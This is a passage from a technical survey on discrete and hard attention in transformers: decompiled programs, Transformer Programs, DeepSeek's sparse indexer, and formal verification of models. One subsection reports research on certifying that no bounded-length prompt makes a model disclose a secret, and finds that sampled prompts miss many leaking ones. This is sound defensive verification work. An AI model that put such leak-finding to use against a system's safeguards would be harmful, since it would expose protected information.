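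### How far the method reaches

The models have at most four layers, four heads per layer and vectors of length 256, and each learned a single synthetic task. They use absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own learned vector. Huang and colleagues chose these embeddings because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for them, but most current language models encode positions differently.

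During training, random offsets shifted the inputs so that the model learned embeddings for all positions, including those that appear only in the longer test inputs. To recognize even-length strings of a's, the recovered program compares the current position with the position of the start marker, and a feed-forward network computes whether the distance is even. This works at every length tested, but the program has no position vectors for inputs longer than those.

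Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain short programs, such as induction heads, for particular tasks, but they have not tested this.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues looked for the limits of such theories by comparing their predictions with what models learn. Four of the seven theories they compared are the star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰ and C-RASP. A fifth, MPC, treats positions as computers that exchange messages of limited size but can do any amount of work on their own. BAPO limits how much information can pass from the first part of a text to the rest. Sensitivity predicts that a task is hard to learn when changing a single input bit often changes the answer.

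They ran three experiments. In the first, they trained and tested four-layer transformers on inputs of the same size, up to 256. In the second, they trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and position encoding. They counted a task as easy if at least one run reached 90 per cent accuracy, adjusted for guessing. In the third, they tested five pretrained language models with reasoning mode off.

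The table gives the number of correct predictions. The last row, which is not one of the seven theories, is what someone would score by calling every task hard:

| Theory | Tasks it calls easy | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
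| TC⁰ | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 0 | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Most tasks were hard, so a theory that mostly predicts "hard" scores well almost automatically. On longer inputs, the star-free theory did no better than always predicting "hard", and on pretrained models every theory did worse. C-RASP's score of 13 out of 16 on longer inputs is more impressive, because C-RASP correctly identified five of the six tasks that models solved. This agrees with the link between short programs and length generalisation.

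Predicting that a task is easy is riskier than predicting that it is hard, partly because training may not find the weights that an existence proof shows are possible. For TC⁰, "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. Several theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but the limits they prove concern arbitrarily long strings. Altabaa and colleagues' models failed on strings of just eight bits, even though a lookup table with 256 entries could store the answer for every such string. Their accuracy was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent even on their training examples.

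Majority and one-hop induction, two of the tasks that models learned, bear directly on attention. Unique-hard attention cannot compute majority, as described earlier. In one-hop induction, the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol after it, so the answer for bcab is c. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot do this, yet in 5 of the 27 combinations the trained models kept working up to the longest inputs. The copying program above performs much the same lookup, but it uses position numbers, which basic C-RASP lacks.

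For a related family of retrieval tasks, Altabaa and colleagues prove that one softmax head of width proportional to m is enough, while any C-RASP program needs size at least on the order of 2ᵐ/m. They conclude that a good theory has to model attention as both soft and content-dependent. Neither result counts against saturated attention, which can average and, given suitable position information, retrieve. But TC⁰, the class that Merrill and colleagues derived for saturated attention, is too loose to be much help, because it predicted success on nine tasks that the models in the first experiment did not learn.

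### Rare errors on the flip-flop task

A model that seems to have learned to retrieve the right item can still occasionally pick the wrong one. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), using the flip-flop task. Each "write", "ignore" or "read" instruction is followed by a bit, and the bit after a "read" must equal the one after the most recent "write". In theory, a two-layer transformer can do this task perfectly.

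The transformers were trained on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". They were then tested on strings with 98 per cent, where the last "write" is often far away, and with 10 per cent, where "writes" are frequent. They made sporadic errors on both kinds. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time, made no errors in any of its 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training data. Among 10,625 transformers, the most effective remedy by far was to train on the rarer kinds of string as well, but even then only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors.

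Softmax attention spreads out over long inputs, which could explain errors when the last "write" is far away, but not errors when it is close. Liu and colleagues also added a penalty for diffuse attention during training. This reduced errors by up to a factor of ten but never eliminated them, and some of the sharpened heads concentrated their attention on the wrong "write".

Suppose a head should attend to the most recent "write". Its score for a write rises by 0.01 with each later position, but it also scores writes of 1 0.05 higher than writes of 0. If a write of 0 comes two positions after a write of 1, the older write scores 0.03 higher and gets more attention. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the attention almost perfectly hard, but the head still selects the wrong position. Liu and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer model can avoid such errors only if its weights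 satisfy an exact condition.

*The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026) adapts the flip-flop task to state space models, which, like LSTMs, process text step by step. Huang and colleagues included an equivalent language among the 17 they tested. Their model scored 100 per cent at every length tested, but they could not decompile it, which fits earlier proofs that C-RASP cannot express the language. They caution that their random test strings did not include the rare cases that Liu and colleagues had designed to provoke errors. The same caution applies to the programs they did recover, since a match between program and model on random strings is weak evidence of a match on rare ones.

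## Transformers designed to route discretely

Huang and colleagues searched for discrete steps in transformers that were not constrained to have them. Other researchers design transformers that require each head to select one position or a fixed number of positions. Gradient descent cannot train such a selection directly, and most of these designs differ mainly in how they work around this limitation.

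### Training through a discrete choice

When a head copies the value at its highest-scoring position, raising the second-highest score has no effect until that score overtakes the highest, and then the output jumps. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which score to raise during training.

Gumbel-softmax sampling replaces the jump with a steep slope. It adds a random number gᵢ to each score zᵢ, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax:

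wᵢ = exp((zᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/τ), where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) and uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1.

With this kind of noise, the chance that position i has the highest noisy score equals its ordinary softmax weight. So at a low temperature, the procedure amounts to drawing one position at random from the softmax distribution, but the weights still have a gradient.

Training usually starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, which researchers call annealing. If the noisy scores of two positions differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of 0.51 at τ = 3 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.01. Starting at the low temperature would bring back the original problem, because the gradient would be close to zero except near a tie.

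A straight-through estimator uses the hard choice when computing the output and the softmax's gradient when updating the weights. The model therefore makes hard choices from the first training step, but it is trained with the gradient of a different function, which can point in the wrong direction.

Another option is to replace the softmax with a function that can give exact zeros. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets negative results to zero, so wᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − t), with t chosen to make the weights add up to 1. Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter α that includes the softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2). Every member with α above 1 can give exact zeros. For two rows of scores, the weights are:

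| Scores | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 0) | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| (4, 3, 0) | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Sparsemax matches hard attention when the top score exceeds the next by at least 1. With a smaller gap, several positions share the weight unequally, but there are finitely many cases, one for each set of positions with nonzero weight. In each case, the weights are linear in the scores. The scores are quadratic in the vectors entering the layer, and the head multiplies the weights by the values, so its output is cubic in those vectors. The degree can triple with every layer, whereas a hard-attention network on a fixed route stays affine at any depth.

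### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert exactly into Python code. As in Tracr, every variable has its own directions in the residual stream. A model starts with the token and the position number, and each head or feed-forward layer adds a new variable without overwriting the old ones. The components obey these rules:

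- A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
- A learned table pairs each possible query value with a single key value. The head selects the nearest position with that key value, or the first token if there is none.
- Some heads count instead, by adding up a whole-number variable over all matching positions.
- A feed-forward layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

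Friedman and colleagues learn the tables and the choice of which variables to read by training a score for each option and sampling with Gumbel-softmax, lowering the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01. After training, they keep the most likely options and switch to true hard attention. Each head then becomes a short function made of if-statements.

A two-layer model with one head per layer learned to complete sequences such as a1b2b2a, where the answer is 1, the number that followed the earlier a. It made no errors on the test set, and its code implements an induction head, like the copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered.

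Friedman and colleagues then trained models on the tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for brackets. In the double histogram task, the model has to output how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one. Accuracy is the share of correct output tokens, for the best of several model sizes and five random starts. The last two columns give the length of the code before and after automatic simplification:

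| Task | Accuracy | Lines of code | Lines after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sorting | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Listing tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 |

Anyone can step through this code in a debugger, but it is often hard to see an algorithm in it. The human-written RASP program for sorting needs two layers with one head each. Friedman and colleagues examined a learned sorting program of about 300 lines and found a collection of heuristics. From early positions in the sequence, one head looks for a 1, and from late positions it looks for a 4. If it finds a 4, an output of 4 becomes more likely at positions 3 to 6. Even this model computes its final output from a weighted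 sum of such hints, with learned weights.

Ordinary transformers did better than those designed to route discretely on most of the tasks, and the gap grew with maximum length and vocabulary size. When both were raised to 16, the largest gap in accuracy exceeded 50 percentage points.

Friedman and colleagues attribute the poor results more to training than to the constraints, because a program that solves the task perfectly often exists. For reversal at this size, two-layer models reached only about 24 per cent accuracy in each of three runs. When the researchers set both attention layers and the feed-forward layer's inputs by hand to match a known solution, and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9, 99.9 and 80.8 per cent. They then set one of these components at a time randomly instead. The model could still learn which variables the feed-forward layer should read, but accuracy stayed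 below 45 per cent for three of the four attention components. The main difficulty, even with annealing, was learning which position to select.

The constrained models performed well on real text. A Transformer Program scored 76.1 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer of similar size. On four text-classification tasks, it was within 3 percentage points of the ordinary model. However, these classification tasks provide little evidence about attention, because a classifier that ignores word order scored 77.8 per cent on movie reviews, almost the same as the Transformer Program's 77.9.

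### Adaptive Transformer Programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changes both the training and the attention. As the temperature falls, the method shifts gradually from Gumbel-softmax to sparsemax with the same noise, so that unlikely options get a probability of exactly zero. Heads can also blend the table-based selection with a second attention pattern based on graded scores, and a small network sets the proportions according to how uncertain the selection is. Counting heads receive extra information about positions.

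The new models matched or beat retrained Transformer Programs on seven of eight small tasks and were 0.12 points worse at sorting. The largest gain was on the double histogram, from 66.78 to 91.81 per cent. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40 per cent on that task, so much of the gain may come from the baseline doing poorly when it was retrained.

Lai-Dang and colleagues also switched the changes on and off for the task of listing tokens by frequency:

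| Version | Accuracy | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 76.44% | 1,334 |
| Only the shift to sparsemax | 73.61% | 920 |
| Only the blended attention | 77.34% | 896 |
| All three changes | 80.80% | 894 |

On its own, the switch to sparsemax made the program shorter and less accurate. The program shrank most for classifying questions by topic, from 5,520 lines to 827, while accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points. These line counts include only active rules and operations, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

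Blending attention improved accuracy but weakens the guarantee that attention is discrete. When the blending proportion is strictly between 0 and 1, the head mixes two attention patterns and may no longer copy from a single position. Accuracy at reversal still fell as the task grew, from 99.99 per cent to 83.11 per cent when the maximum length doubled to 16, and to 59.35 per cent when the vocabulary doubled as well.

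### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs handle categories and small whole numbers, while the Discrete Transformer, introduced in *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), works with real numbers. Its residual stream is a list of numbers, and each component appends one. A head reads one number as its query and one as its key, converts both to vectors, and computes scores from these vectors and the distance between positions. It then copies a number from the selected position unchanged, like a pointer in a conventional program. Small feed-forward networks do all the arithmetic, normally taking two numbers and returning one. Training uses Lai-Dang and colleagues' shift to sparsemax, with the temperature falling from 10.0 to 0.1.

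To turn a trained model into code, Zhang and colleagues test whether each head reads from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. Heads that fit neither pattern did not affect the result. For the feed-forward networks, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs.

In one task, the model had to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. A head fetched the previous bit b, and symbolic regression described the feed-forward network, given b and the current bit a, as

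v = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61.

The output layer computed −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b. Multiplying this out and rounding gives a + b − 2ab, which is 0 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ.

Zhang and colleagues compared the Discrete Transformer's programs with those from MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks. Of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the Discrete Transformer's programs were perfect on 20 and those from MIPS on 21. The Discrete Transformer's programs had only small errors on five other tasks, which MIPS does not apply to because they involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the symbolic regression could not express, and the sequences had only 10 items.

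In tasks that require tracking a running state, the model could read its earlier outputs. This probably explains its perfect score on parity, a task ordinary transformers fail, since it only had to combine the previous answer with the current bit.

At each training epoch, Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's loss with soft selections to its loss after forcing every selection to its top option. The difference measures hardening fidelity. The ordinary loss fell first, so for a while the model could do the task but its hardened copy could not. The difference dropped only later, as the temperature came down and the components' choices of which variables to read stopped changing.

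In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to compute the maximum of the last two numbers. It normally learned b + max(0, a − b), which puts the branch in a ReLU. When they removed the feed-forward networks, an attention head learned to select the larger number instead, so the branch moved into attention. *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers* (Rafiuddin and Khan, 2026) adds a separate controller for branching, which uses Gumbel-softmax to choose among four operations: ASSIGN, ADD, COMPARE and BRANCH.

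Pointers are poorly suited to averaging, so Zhang and colleagues had to bring back soft attention to compute a running mean. They note that without soft attention, combining information from many positions may require more layers as the sequence gets longer.

### Trained selection in DeepSeek's models

Some of the largest language models also make discrete selections, but for speed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a small component called an indexer that runs before attention in each layer. For the token at position t, it gives every earlier token s the score

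I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t) · k(s)),

where the sum runs over the indexer's own heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

Selecting the top 2,048 tokens has the same gradient problem as selecting the top one. DeepSeek avoids it by training the indexer with a separate loss, which measures how far the softmax of the indexer's scores is from the main attention weights summed over all heads. DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps, then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor on standard benchmarks and scored four points higher on one long-text test.

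As with top-k attention applied after training, the selection of tokens is discrete but their weights are continuous. The formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows that each head applies an ordinary softmax to the selected tokens. For the first 2,048 tokens of a text, no selection takes place because the set includes every available token.

At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁷⁹ possible sets of 2,048 tokens for one query in one layer. Most of these sets surely never occur, but an analysis that covers all inputs would have to rule them out.

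*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first uses softmax weights to merge each group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, and the indexer then selects among the entries. Each query also attends to a window of recent tokens, regardless of what the indexer selects. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and attend to all of the compressed text. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that use a cache compressed 128 to 1, so nearly half of these layers make no selection.

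*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network that used sparse attention from the start of training. Some of its layers reuse the set of entries an earlier layer selected, so they add no new cases. In the second half of the network, the first selecting layer also makes a list of candidates, from which later layers must choose their 512 entries. In the report's example of 16,384 candidates, there are still about 10⁹⁸⁸ possible sets.

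Layers may behave more alike than they appear to from these numbers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets in this kind of attention, which the GLM-5 models also use. Its method lets a layer use the previous indexer's selection instead of waiting for its own. *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up the search with an approximate selector and measures what share of the exact top set it recovers. A nearly correct set may be good enough for serving a model, but if we read the selection as a branch, a slightly different set is a different branch, and the branch the model takes then depends on the software that runs it.

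### Discreteness against accuracy and scale

The designs with stronger guarantees of discreteness have been tested only at smaller scale. A Transformer Program is discrete in every component up to its final vote, but Friedman and colleagues tested it on at most 16 symbols in the algorithmic tasks and on short texts otherwise. DeepSeek's models handle up to a million tokens, but their design guarantees only which entries each query can read. Their good performance shows that a model can do without most positions at each step, but because DeepSeek kept graded weights, it doesn't show that a model can do without those too.

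The small models also provide little evidence about ordinary transformers. In the Discrete Transformer, the loss was already low while the selections were still soft, and the falling temperature then pushed them to become discrete. Ordinary training has no such temperature schedule, so a model that solves its task with soft attention has no comparable pressure to make its selections discrete. Friedman and colleagues' ordinary transformers also beat the constrained ones on most tasks, which suggests that they learned solutions that the constrained training could not reach or the constraints did not allow.

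DeepSeek-V3.2 is closer to a test of an ordinary model because it began as one. But its developers retrained all its weights with the selection switched on, so its performance shows that a trained model can adapt to selecting 2,048 tokens. It doesn't show how well the original weights would have worked without that retraining, which the top-k experiments on unmodified models come closer to testing.

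## Verifying transformers through their discrete routing

Verification means proving that a model has some property on every input in a given set. An analyst may want to prove that no small change to an image alters its label, or that no string makes a model produce a forbidden output. Discrete attention lets the analyst divide the proof into cases, one for each route, with a simpler function to analyse in each case. How much this helps depends on the number of routes and on what the model can compute within each one.

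### Counting, pruning and merging routes

Under a causal mask, position i can select any of the first i positions, so a unique-hard head on n tokens has 1 × 2 × … × n = n! conceivable routes, which is 24 for four tokens. A model with two layers of two heads has 24⁴ = 331,776 combinations of these routes. Saturated attention has more, because position i can select any of the 2ⁱ − 1 non-empty subsets of the first i positions. One saturated head on four tokens has 1 × 3 × 7 × 15 = 315 routes, and four heads have about 9.8 billion combinations. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of unique-hard routes has about 2.6 million digits, before counting ReLU patterns.

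Most of these routes cannot occur. Each input takes only one route, so the 16 binary strings of length four use at most 16 of the 331,776. This limit doesn't help much with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which allows 10²⁰ texts of length four, and it disappears when the embeddings can vary continuously. The weights impose further limits. If a head ranks positions in the same order for every query, its selection changes only when a new token outscores all the earlier ones. Each token after the first either changes the selection or leaves it alone, so the head has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ routes for n tokens, or 8 instead of 24 for four tokens.

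An analyst can prune impossible routes during the analysis. Suppose a head's score for position 1 stays between 4 and 5 and its score for position 2 stays between 1 and 3 for all inputs of interest. The head then never selects position 2, so the analyst can discard every route that includes this choice. If the ranges overlap, a solver can check whether the inequalities that define a route have a common solution. In the two-layer example, ruling out one combination of first-layer choices removes 576 complete routes. However, the inequalities are generally quadratic, so each check can take a lot of computation.

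Routes can also merge. If positions 2 and 3 hold identical vectors, a head can copy either with the same result. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to saturated transformers with one head per layer and no masks or position embeddings. There, all positions with the same letter hold the same vector in every layer, so a head selects either all of them or none. With *m* letters, an end marker and *a* attention layers, there are at most 2^((*m*+1)²*a*) combinations of selections, whatever the string's length. For two letters and two layers, the limit is 262,144. Without merging, a single saturated head on ten positions would have about 10³⁰ routes.

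Most language models use a causal mask and position information, so the same word usually has a different vector at each position. An analysis of such a model could still merge similar cases, but it would have to bound the differences between them.

### Emptiness and large counters

Theorists mostly study verification through two questions: whether a transformer accepts any string (emptiness) and whether two transformers accept the same strings (equivalence). If a transformer accepts exactly the strings that violate some rule, proving that it accepts none proves that no violation exists.

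An algorithm can answer both questions for unique-hard transformers with masks and no position embeddings, because every such transformer has an equivalent formula in temporal logic. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that memory exponential in the size of the model is always enough, and that some models require exponential memory.

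The proof shows that a small transformer can force every string it accepts to be extremely long. It starts with a counter. Consider strings of the form

0000a#0001b#0010c#…#1111b#

where each block contains a four-bit number, a letter and a marker. At each #, a B-RASP attention line finds the previous # and checks that the number has increased by exactly 1. Another attention line finds the previous letter and checks that the two letters are allowed to be neighbours. The string has to count from 0000 to 1111, so the shortest string the program accepts has 96 symbols. With 20 bits instead of four, the shortest has about 23 million symbols, although the program is only slightly longer.

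The construction then repeats the count many times and treats each repetition as one row of a grid with 2ᴺ columns, where N is the number of bits. From any cell, a head can look up the most recent cell with the same number, which is the cell in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can therefore check that neighbouring cells fit together horizontally and vertically. This lets it check a step-by-step record of a computer with 2ᴺ memory cells, where each row shows the memory after one step. The transformer accepts some string exactly when that computer reaches its accepting state, so deciding emptiness is as hard as predicting what a computer with exponentially large memory will do.

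If the simulated computer counts through every 2ⁿ-bit number, the shortest accepted string has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 6 that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so testing short strings cannot settle the question. The same construction shows that the smallest equivalent finite-state machine can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. An analyst who first converts the transformer into such a machine may therefore get one too large to store.

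The counter must find the nearest earlier marker, which requires breaking ties to the right. For transformers that attend only to earlier positions and break ties to the left, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the emptiness problem is in NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and it lies within EXPSPACE.

### Averaging and undecidability

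Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide emptiness in every case for saturated or softmax transformers, even those with only two attention layers, no masks and no position embeddings. Their proof uses attention to multiply. For example, the string aabbb followed by an end marker has six positions. A head that averages over all positions can compute the fraction of a's, 2/6. A ReLU step then keeps this value at the three b's and sets it to 0 everywhere else. Averaging again gives (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by 6².

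In this way, a transformer can evaluate any polynomial in the letter counts and accept exactly the strings whose counts solve a given equation. A general test for emptiness would therefore determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm solves it. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones.

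Uniform attention leaves only one route for each input length, as in a compiled C-RASP model. The difficulty comes from exact counting on strings of unlimited length, which requires numbers whose precision grows with the string, rather than from the number of routes. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that the problem becomes decidable when the model uses fixed-width arithmetic, though it is still NEXP-hard in some of the settings the paper covers.

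### Prompts of bounded length

A deployed model accepts inputs only up to a maximum length, so one could in principle try them all. *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model disclose a secret. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, anyone can check a suspicious prompt by running it. Certifying that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete, so unless NP and co-NP are equal, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly. The result holds even for a model with two attention layers, one head in each, and numbers whose precision grows only logarithmically.

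With a single attention layer and one head, certification can be easy even though the weights are graded. Suppose the query is fixed and the model discloses the secret when b + A/B is positive. Here b is a constant, A is the sum of wᵢvᵢ over all positions i, and B is the sum of the unnormalised weights wᵢ. Since B is positive, the condition is equivalent to

Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ + b) > 0.

Each position now contributes a separate term, so an analyst can find the worst prompt by choosing the worst token at each position independently. With ten positions and two options for each, this takes 20 calculations instead of 1,024. Feng and Stiller extend the method to models whose earlier layers attend only to short stretches of neighbouring tokens, if the last step uses exact fractions. With a second head, the condition contains products of sums, so the best choice at one position depends on the choices at the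 others.

Their experiments show that a sample of prompts can miss secrets a model would reveal. They trained versions of two Qwen3 models to remember invented secrets, then ran 4,096 prompts for each of 48 combinations of secret and model. In 30 combinations, at least one prompt revealed the secret, and in 13 of those, no more than seven did. A random sample of 256 prompts would, on average, have missed every revealing prompt in 41 per cent of the 30 combinations.

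### Why hard problems can still have useful tools

A complexity result describes the worst case, which may be very different from the models people want to check. Verifying ReLU networks is also hard in the worst case, yet developers have built practical tools for it and compare them in an annual competition. Such a tool can be useful even if it reaches no answer for some models, as long as it never certifies a false claim.

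Bergsträßer and colleagues say that such tools still largely cannot handle transformers, but they note that their hardness proof requires models that encode very large counters. One way forward would be to identify transformers that cannot encode such counters, which might be easier to verify. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether ordinary training produces such compact and complicated counters.

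### Model checking for C-RASP

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built a checker for C-RASP, the language that moves information between positions only by counting. Checking whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string is undecidable, so no checker can succeed on every program. Their checker translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and passes the result to Kind 2, an existing model checker.

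A Lustre variable is an endless stream of values, one for each time step, so the translation treats positions in a string as moments in time. In the C-RASP program for balanced brackets, V is true wherever more brackets have closed than opened, and C counts these violations. In Lustre, that count becomes a running total:

Nv = if V then 1 else 0

Cv = (0 -> pre(Cv)) + Nv

The expression in brackets is 0 at the first step and the previous value of Cv at every later step. For the string `)(`, the values of Cv are 0, 0, 1 and 1. C-RASP works on finite strings, so the translation also adds an end-of-input symbol.

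Kind 2 can then check whether a program accepts every string, whether two programs accept the same strings, or whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. If the property fails, Kind 2 returns a string as a counterexample. Such model checkers can use induction to cover strings of every length. For example, Cv starts at 0 or 1 and no step lowers it, so it can never return to 0 after a violation.

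Jiang and colleagues tested the checker as part of a search for short programs. In one experiment, they gave the system a correct program for each of 18 languages and asked for a simpler one. The system changed candidate programs at random, kept the promising changes and sent candidates to Kind 2. Each counterexample became a new test case. With a limit of 300 seconds, the system found a provably equivalent program for 15 of the languages, including majority and balanced brackets. Verification took 10.0 to 90.8 seconds per language, or roughly two to four seconds per round.

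In another experiment, the system had to find a program that fitted a set of labelled examples and accepted only strings allowed by a partial specification. It succeeded on 11 of the 18 languages, and verification took 6.3 to 48.2 seconds. These times are encouraging for proofs that cover strings of every length, although the programs have at most a few dozen lines.

The checker compares one program with another, so it cannot detect a mistake in the specification. For example, Jiang and colleagues describe one benchmark language as the strings that contain at least one a, but the program they print for it accepts the strings that contain at least one b.

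A larger gap separates the program from a trained transformer. Jiang and colleagues know of no method for extracting a C-RASP program from a trained model's weights, and their own system learns programs from example strings. They also trained transformers on many of the same tasks. On majority, a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 symbols was 97.7 per cent accurate on strings of 101 to 150 symbols. A proof about the majority program does not apply to this transformer on the strings it gets wrong.

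Huang and colleagues' decompiler starts from trained weights, but it accepts a program that matches the model on only 90 per cent of sampled inputs. Verifying the model would require proving that the program and the model agree on every input, or bounding how far their outputs can differ.

### Transferring a proof to the softmax model

Yang and Chiang warn that theorems about saturated transformers do not automatically apply to softmax ones. But a proof about a surrogate, a simpler model that uses hard attention in place of softmax, can apply to the softmax model if the two models' outputs are close enough.

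For one attention layer, the bound is simple. Let e be the weight that softmax gives to positions other than the selected one, and suppose that no value vector is longer than v. The softmax output differs from the hard output by

Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼ − v*),

where the sum runs over the other positions and v* is the selected value. Each difference has length at most 2v and the weights add up to e, so the output changes by at most 2ev.

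Suppose that v = 3 and that the decision stays the same as long as the head's output moves by less than 0.5. Over 128 positions, the leakage formula gives a worst-case leaked weight of 0.006 for a gap of 10 and 0.46 for a gap of 5. With a gap of 10, the output moves by at most 0.036, so the proof carries over. With a gap of 5, the bound is 2.76, so the proof does not carry over, although the decision may still be correct. The proof holds for any leak below about 0.083, which with a gap of 10 covers texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

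The gap must be large enough on every input that the proof covers. Since the gap shrinks to zero at the boundary between two routes, transfer by this bound works only for inputs some distance away. For deeper models, the multi-layer error bound described earlier is far too loose to help.

Near a boundary, a different argument can sometimes verify the decision, however much weight leaks. The softmax output is a weighted average of the values. If the decision depends linearly on that output, and every position that could receive weight would lead to the right decision on its own, then any mixture of them does too.

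### Compact proofs for max-of-K

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a related argument to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of trained softmax transformers. Their models take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starts, which averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

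They first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention score depends mainly on the number at the attended position and rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in that number. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number gets the highest output score. This works even when attention is not hard. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, a typical model would give the largest number a weight of only about 0.53. The remaining 0.47 would leak to the other positions, which would rule out a transfer from hard attention in the example above.

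The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that softmax produces a weighted average. For the input 10, 25, 40, 7, this proof keeps the largest number and the last one and replaces the others with copies of a single number, as in 10, 10, 40, 7 or 25, 25, 40, 7. If the model is correct on all these simplified inputs, in every order that matters, it must also be correct on the original. Many inputs share the same simplified versions, so there are far fewer inputs to check.

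The shortest useful proofs rely on more of the mechanism. For example, they approximate the table of attention scores by its main pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, and put a worst-case bound on whatever is left over. The results, averaged over the 151 models, were:

| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
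| Use weighted averages to reduce the inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The resulting guarantee of 95.3 per cent still allows errors on almost 800,000 inputs, without identifying them. The third proof saves much less additional computation. It also lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, because it bounds several parts of the model separately and assumes that the worst case occurs in all of them at once.

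Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. When they approximated three matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy guarantee was worthless. The parts left out of the approximations had no recognisable structure to explain why their errors did not accumulate. The method also does not yet handle feed-forward networks or layer normalisation. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of how errors typically combine, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

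### Bounding softmax directly

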